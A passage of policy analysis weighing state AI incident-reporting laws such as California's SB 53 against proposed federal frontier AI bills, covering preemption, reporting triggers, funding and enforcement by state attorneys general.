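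Supporters of a national law also want to avoid what they call a patchwork of state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one standard for several subjects, including incident reporting. For now the complaint is weak, because the three states share a definition and sending each of them the same few sentences is only a nuisance. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with later state bills moving toward it.

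The complaint will become stronger if one state widens its reporting trigger and the others don't. OpenAI would prefer states to move together toward protections that Congress could later adopt, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "seems kinda like normal federalism to me", according to The Next Web. The strategy could slow reform, because California would have to wait for New York and Illinois before fixing a definition that both states copied from it.

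The stronger argument for the states is that no federal reporting duty exists to replace theirs. Several federal drafts would have restricted state laws anyway. The June discussion draft would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws while letting Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three proposals that Transformer compared in December, including Jacobs's, would all leave stronger state laws in place.

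If Congress overrides state laws and state duties end on the day the federal law passes, developers might go months without a legal duty to report incidents. The July text gives the under secretary 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that Congress should displace state laws only if the federal system is strong, and then only on the exact subjects it covers. A reasonable further condition would be that the federal office is already receiving and reviewing reports.

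A federal office could also afford expertise that a state probably can't. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to LawAI. That is about 160 times the yearly amount proposed for SB 53 at Cal OES, though the center would also have had to oversee transparency rules and independent verifiers. But Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and the office would answer to an administration that opposes state AI laws and might not want to enforce a federal one.

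The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses the risk of federal inaction by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue developers themselves. Developers would file one report, a federal office would assess it, and a state could act if the federal government didn't. But the US attorney general could take over. A federal lawsuit would pause any state case already filed over the same violations, and no state could file a new one against that company until the federal case ended. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore bring a weak case and settle it. Congress could prevent this by letting the state's case continue.

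CSIS regards the states as test beds whose results should inform a federal law, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's experience to provide evidence for federal policy. California can provide that evidence on incident reporting only if developers file reports. If the present definition produces one or two reports a year, Congress will learn very little from California about how many incidents a broader rule would bring in, how long officials need to assess them, or which ones deserve attention.
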